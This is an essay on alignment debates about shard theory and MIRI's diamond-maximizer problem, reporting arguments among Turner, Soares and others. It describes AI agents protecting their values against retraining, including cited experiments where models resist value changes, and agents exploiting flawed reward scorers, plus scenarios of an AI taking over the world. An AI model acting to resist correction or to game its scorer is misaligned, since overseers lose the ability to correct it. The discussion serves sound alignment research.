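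Even if the diamond shard becomes sophisticated enough to defend itself, it has to do so at the right time. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, argues that nobody knows how to control the timing of this step, which it calls lock-in. An agent that starts protecting its values too early will preserve simple goals its designers did not want, while one that starts too late will already have learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The post compares lock-in to a person avoiding heroin because they know how strongly it would act on their brain's reward system.

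Turner replied that he had raised many of the same open questions himself. He was not convinced that the timing had to fall within a narrow window, with failure on either side. He thought values might form so robustly that the obvious training methods would work, in which case the problem could be easy even though no one was justified in saying so. Soares asked how anyone would find out, since designers have to make many choices before they know which ones matter. Another commenter argued that "lock-in" was too strong a word, because people reflect and still change their moral views, and they don't usually re-engineer their tastes to fit their principles. Soares answered that what happens in people by default need not happen in an AI trained by reinforcement.

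Turner's distinction is fair, but it does not help a designer much. His story needs the agent to become reflective after the diamond shard controls its decisions and before further training weakens that shard, and he gives no way to measure when either happens. According to the January 2023 post, researchers could already study how different training tasks produce different goals in moderately complex games, but predicting when an agent will begin to protect its goals seemed much further off.

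The question of where reflection leads came up again in a later LessWrong thread on shard theory in light of chain of thought, the written reasoning that language models produce before they answer. One participant thought shard theory described current language models fairly well, but expected more intelligent and reflective models to become, by default, something close to maximizers, pursuing whichever goals had won a complicated internal competition. Another participant had made a similar criticism, but noted that a well-known summary of shard theory lists the rise of the more agent-like shards among the theory's claims. If that summary is right, the two sides agree that a few shards may take over, but disagree about whether designers can tell in advance which ones.

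### Evidence from people and from models

Commenters on Soares's post considered humans as a precedent. One, lc, asked whether people would stop having children as they became more intelligent and powerful, given all the other desires evolution gave them. Another replied that fertility already falls with education and income, and that concern about suffering has led some people to favour the end of all life, including their own descendants. lc answered that no country has low fertility across its whole population, and that some people with access to contraception and education still have large families. lc took this to suggest that the difficulties Soares described were real but did not guarantee complete failure.

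The example gives Turner some support, because a value can survive a great deal of reflection in at least some minds. But lc's answer depends on some people keeping the value when others lose it. In Turner's story a single agent takes over the world, so if reflection removes its interest in diamonds, no other agent will keep making them.

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence about whether trained values are coherent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes, then checked how well a single scale of value could account for the choices. It accounted for them better in larger models, which were also less willing to accept big changes to their future values. Both results fit Turner's expectation that more capable agents will become more consistent and will want to stay as they are.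 The researchers could also change a model's preferences by fine-tuning it, so a model's stated wish to keep certain values doesn't prove that they will last.

Such measurements call for caution. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express can shift considerably with minor changes in how researchers present the questions. Consistent answers to one layout are therefore weak evidence of a stable underlying value. The shifts could also mean that models' values depend on context, as shard theory holds, but a shard should respond to something more meaningful than the format of a question.

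Whether values persist through further training seems to depend on the training. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak, Kamath and colleagues tracked the values that models expressed at successive stages of training. Training models to imitate example answers largely set those values, and later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them. That is encouraging for a plan that relies on forming the right shard early. But when the researchers used artificial data designed to shift values, the same data produced different results depending on the training algorithm. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code also suggests that late training can override the effects of earlier training.

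Researchers have also found that models sometimes act to preserve their values when they believe training will change those values. This supports Turner's claim that an agent with a goal will tend to protect it, which is the part of his argument that critics such as Soares have least reason to doubt. It doesn't show which goal the agent will be protecting by the time it can rewrite itself. None of the models in these experiments had to resolve conflicts among its own goals and then continue with the result, so the second row of the table remains a guess.

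## Would an AI that makes many diamonds solve the problem?

Suppose the diamond shard survives reflection and the AI turns a good part of the universe into diamonds. Soares's last objection is that even this would not solve the diamond maximizer problem. He distinguishes three achievements:

- building an AI that makes a little diamond;
- building an AI that probably makes a decent amount of diamond while spending lots of resources on other things;
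- building an AI that definitely optimizes for diamond.

Soares considered an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond to be more progress than one that makes a little, but MIRI's problem was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for diamond. MIRI allowed unrealistic simplifications because it wanted to learn how to point a mind at targets in general. Soares did not think Turner's plan would teach this, since he saw it as training an AI around diamonds and hoping that some concern for them would last.

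### What Soares wanted researchers to learn

Soares had long said that most of the alignment problem was directing powerful cognition at any target at all, not choosing the target. Some readers thought he meant that every practical AI would have a "goal slot", a single place in its design that holds its objective, and that the challenge was to fill it correctly. He tried to correct this misunderstanding in January 2023.

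Soares expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate goal. Their eventual behavior will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. He thinks a superintelligent AI will eventually resolve these tensions and pursue a particular goal, but by then it won't let anyone change that goal. Designers would therefore have to make the AI aimable beforehand by giving it something close to a goal slot that stays stable when the AI reflects. Soares doubts they will manage this if they only try to work out how to build a mind.

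Soares said the diamond maximizer problem was meant to draw researchers' attention to this challenge. He thought people had misunderstood it, because they kept proposing training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He did not name Turner, but the description fits his earlier criticism of Turner's plan.

Soares's tangled early mind is close to Turner's collection of shards, and Soares's view doesn't require the finished AI to want only one thing. One commenter on the January post imagined an AI that wants water and then learns that water can contain ordinary or heavy hydrogen. It might waste resources switching between the two, decide that it only ever wanted heavy water, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water. The commenter took Soares to be predicting only that capable agents will stop working against themselves.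 A stable agent could therefore have mixed goals, and the disagreement with Turner is about whether its designers can choose the mixture in advance.

In a later discussion of aimability, an engineer asked why anyone would give an AI such a grand goal when they could ask it to plan a diamond factory, order the equipment and check each day's construction against the plans as separate tasks. Someone defending MIRI's view replied that a sensible developer would work this way, and that nobody needs to build a diamond maximizer. They argued that solving the problem would show that researchers understood goal-directed thinking better, which might help them build AI from parts they can test, predict and limit.

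### Did MIRI choose the wrong problem?

Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve the diamond maximizer problem. He thinks it is probably extremely hard to get an agent that settles on maximizing one ordinary quantity, and calls such agents "anti-natural". He also thinks MIRI should not have chosen this as a subproblem of alignment. In a footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he says the equivalent of his story for human values would be an AI that really helps people, among other goals, without perfectly maximizing those values.

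Turner also disagreed that people would learn nothing from his plan. He argued that recommending deep learning for computer vision is useful even if the person recommending it can't say how the trained network will work inside or write equally good visual features by hand. Similarly, if nobody knows how to make an AI care about anything in the outside world, a plausible plan for getting an AI to make real diamonds is progress. He added that the problems in his plan stay solved once someone solves them. If trainers learn how to form a good diamond concept in the AI, that part is finished, whereas a more robust reward model can always be cheated in another way.

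The comparison with vision works for discovering a method, but it doesn't help much with deciding when to trust one. Researchers can test a vision network on thousands of new images and discard it if it fails. In Turner's story, the AI takes over the world before its shards reach a final settlement, so its makers can't discard it if that settlement leaves out diamonds. Soares wants an understanding that would justify confidence before the takeover. But nobody had that understanding for a maximizer either. One commenter in the aimability discussion knew of no real system that robustly maximizes any fixed quantity, even one that nobody chose.

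### Plans that fool the scorer

Turner's objection to the original problem goes further, because he thinks the assumption of unlimited computing power leads researchers towards a bad design. If computation is free, the obvious agent considers every possible plan, predicts what each would do, gives each a score and carries out the plan with the highest score. In symbols, it chooses

p* = argmax S(p), where S(p) = D(p) + e(p)

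Here D(p) is the amount of diamond that plan p would produce, and e(p) is the error in its score. A plan can score highly because it makes many diamonds or because its score is much too high. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one with an enormous error. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be overestimated.

Suppose one plan in a million misleads the scorer into giving it a million points, and no other plan scores above 100. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans. An agent that considers three random plans has about a 3 in a million chance of including a misleading one. If it considers ten million, the chance is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The agent will choose a misleading plan whenever it finds one.

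Turner gives several examples of how this could happen. If the scorers are people who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would yield, some sequence of actions will impair their minds and make them report a huge number. If the scorer counts diamonds 100 years from now, the highest-scoring plan may be to have many diamonds only at that moment. The problem also arises if the score is how strongly the agent's own diamond shard responds, since a search through all plans will find the one that activates the shard most. Simpler goals, such as planting flowers, don't avoid the problem, so Turner blames the design rather than the goal.

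Turner illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares only about doing what his mother would rate highly, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well for their own sake. They act alike at first, but as the first child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get better ratings. Eventually he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would make his model of her give a rating of ten million. The second child has no reason to look for such a trick because it would not be hard work. Turner's diamond-valuing agent is meant to resemble the second child.

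This is a strong argument against building an AI that searches for high scores from a flawed scorer, but a weaker one against MIRI's choice of problem. Yudkowsky's formula counts the carbon bonds that actually exist, so a fake diamond adds nothing to the true total. Errors come in when the agent estimates that total using its own model of the world, and the problem is how to connect that model to the world correctly. Turner thinks researchers won't find a scorer that withstands such a search and that a well-designed agent doesn't need one.

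### How is this different from thinking hard?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in a comment how this differs from thinking long and hard. He gave the example of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Someone might predict that considering many more possibilities would lead them to waste their life on philosophy, or to fall for a far-fetched argument about AI, instead of helping people. By Turner's reasoning, their wish to help should make them stop thinking.

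Turner answered that thinking hard is different from looking for plans that fool you. If you expect an idea to make you waste your life and pursue it anyway, you have made a mistake by your own standards. He agreed that people sometimes do this, but said that intelligent people want to avoid it and can avoid kinds of thinking they expect to mislead them. An agent built to find high scores would instead seek out ideas that mislead it.

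Another commenter thought Turner's later argument about misleading plans put too much trust in good intentions. The commenter argued that many strange religions and ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. To match the abilities of human society, an AI might have to explore as many ideas as society does, and it might come across even more dangerous ones in unfamiliar territory. Turner replied that the example of religion made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but he still considered it much worse to build an agent that wants to find them.

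In the example with ten million plans, the agent would have to avoid 99.9% of the misleading ones to reduce its chance of encountering any to about 1%. Wanting to avoid them helps only if the agent can recognise them without examining them closely.

An agent can also go wrong without meeting anything that looks like a trick. In one objection to Turner, an AI that wants diamonds discovers a way to make them with less energy but some impurities. It isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. If it accepts a looser standard each time this saves energy, it may end up making something its trainers would not call diamond. Turner's plan doesn't require a written definition, but the agent would still need some way to settle such cases.

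### Are partly right values enough?

Turner wanted an AI that makes lots of diamonds, so his proposal could succeed by his own standard even if the AI also spent resources on other things. Soares doubted that the proposal would achieve even that. He expected the AI's mixture of goals to lead it to fill the universe with something other than diamond, even if it had a diamond shard. Turner asked why the diamond shard wouldn't oppose that plan.

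Turner and Wentworth discussed a similar question in the comments under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. Turner expected a larger number of interests to improve the odds that one was right. He also said he would much rather have a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it. The gamble would yield twice as much diamond on average, so Yudkowsky's formula would favour it. Someone who values the first 10% much more than the last 10% would take the guarantee, and could likewise prefer a reliable partial success to a risky attempt at a maximizer.

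Wentworth could imagine a case in which the number of interests would matter. If every shard could veto plans, the shard the designers intended would block any plan that left it worse off than before. But he thought this would require very intelligent shards, at least one of which matched the designers' intention exactly.

Turner also argued that people can have different values without becoming enemies, as when one person likes coffee and another doesn't. Wentworth replied that liking coffee means wanting to drink it, not wanting the universe to be full of it, so the two people have little to fight over. Turner then imagined someone who objects to other people drinking coffee but otherwise shares the coffee drinker's values. He said that person might be a nuisance, but the coffee drinker could still have a good life, and the objector's other values might suppress the objection.

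Turner's example depends on the two people sharing most of their values. Wentworth's distinction helps predict what a mixed AI would do. A shard that likes looking at diamonds might be satisfied with a few, while one that wants to acquire as many as possible could use every resource available. If the AI's other shards were easy to satisfy, most of the universe might still go to diamonds. But people might get very little if the AI's concern for them were easy to satisfy.

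Wentworth also thought that losing one value could ruin the rest. He cited Yudkowsky's argument that a future without boredom would be a dystopia, because minds that never got bored might repeat one favourite experience forever. Turner didn't address this example in the exchange.

Diamonds are a limited stand-in for human values. If only diamonds count, an AI that gives them 10% of its resources achieves roughly 10% of what it could have. But if a good future needs three things together, so that its value is x₁ × x₂ × x₃, then a future with none of one is worth nothing, however much it has of the other two. Turner expected the human version of his story to be harder. He said it would need a range of values, and that a shard for satisfying humans would probably be bad if it were the only one concerned with people.

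### Will people keep having children?

The thread about human fertility under Soares's post was also about partial success. lc, who had raised the question, was challenging what lc described as MIRI's view that there is more than a 99% chance that an AI trained to care about humans would not care about them at all and would turn the universe into "uniform squiggles".

The commenter who replied thought there was a substantial chance that humans would eventually stop having human children, though they weren't defending that figure. Technology has made it easier to satisfy other desires, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. Some religions that encourage large families have also lost influence. People still have children when fertility is below replacement, but if it stays there, the number of descendants eventually falls to zero.

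As lc pointed out, some people still have large families, and their descendants can come to outnumber everyone else. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that replacement is 2.1 children per woman and 95% of the population has 1.4. That group shrinks by a third each generation, so after ten generations it is less than 2% of its original size. If the other 5% has 3.15 children per woman and passes on the preference for large families, it grows about 58-fold in that time, to nearly three times the size of the whole original population. A weak diamond shard inside a single AI could not multiply like this.

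lc noted that some people have children as if they valued them for their own sake, although evolution had not planned for any of the problems Soares described. lc therefore thought ordinary training might be closer to a limited "1% success" than Soares's argument suggested, and that simple changes might greatly improve the odds of survival. But lc did not find this reassuring, and said the future they expected would be extremely terrible, perhaps even worse than one full of squiggles.
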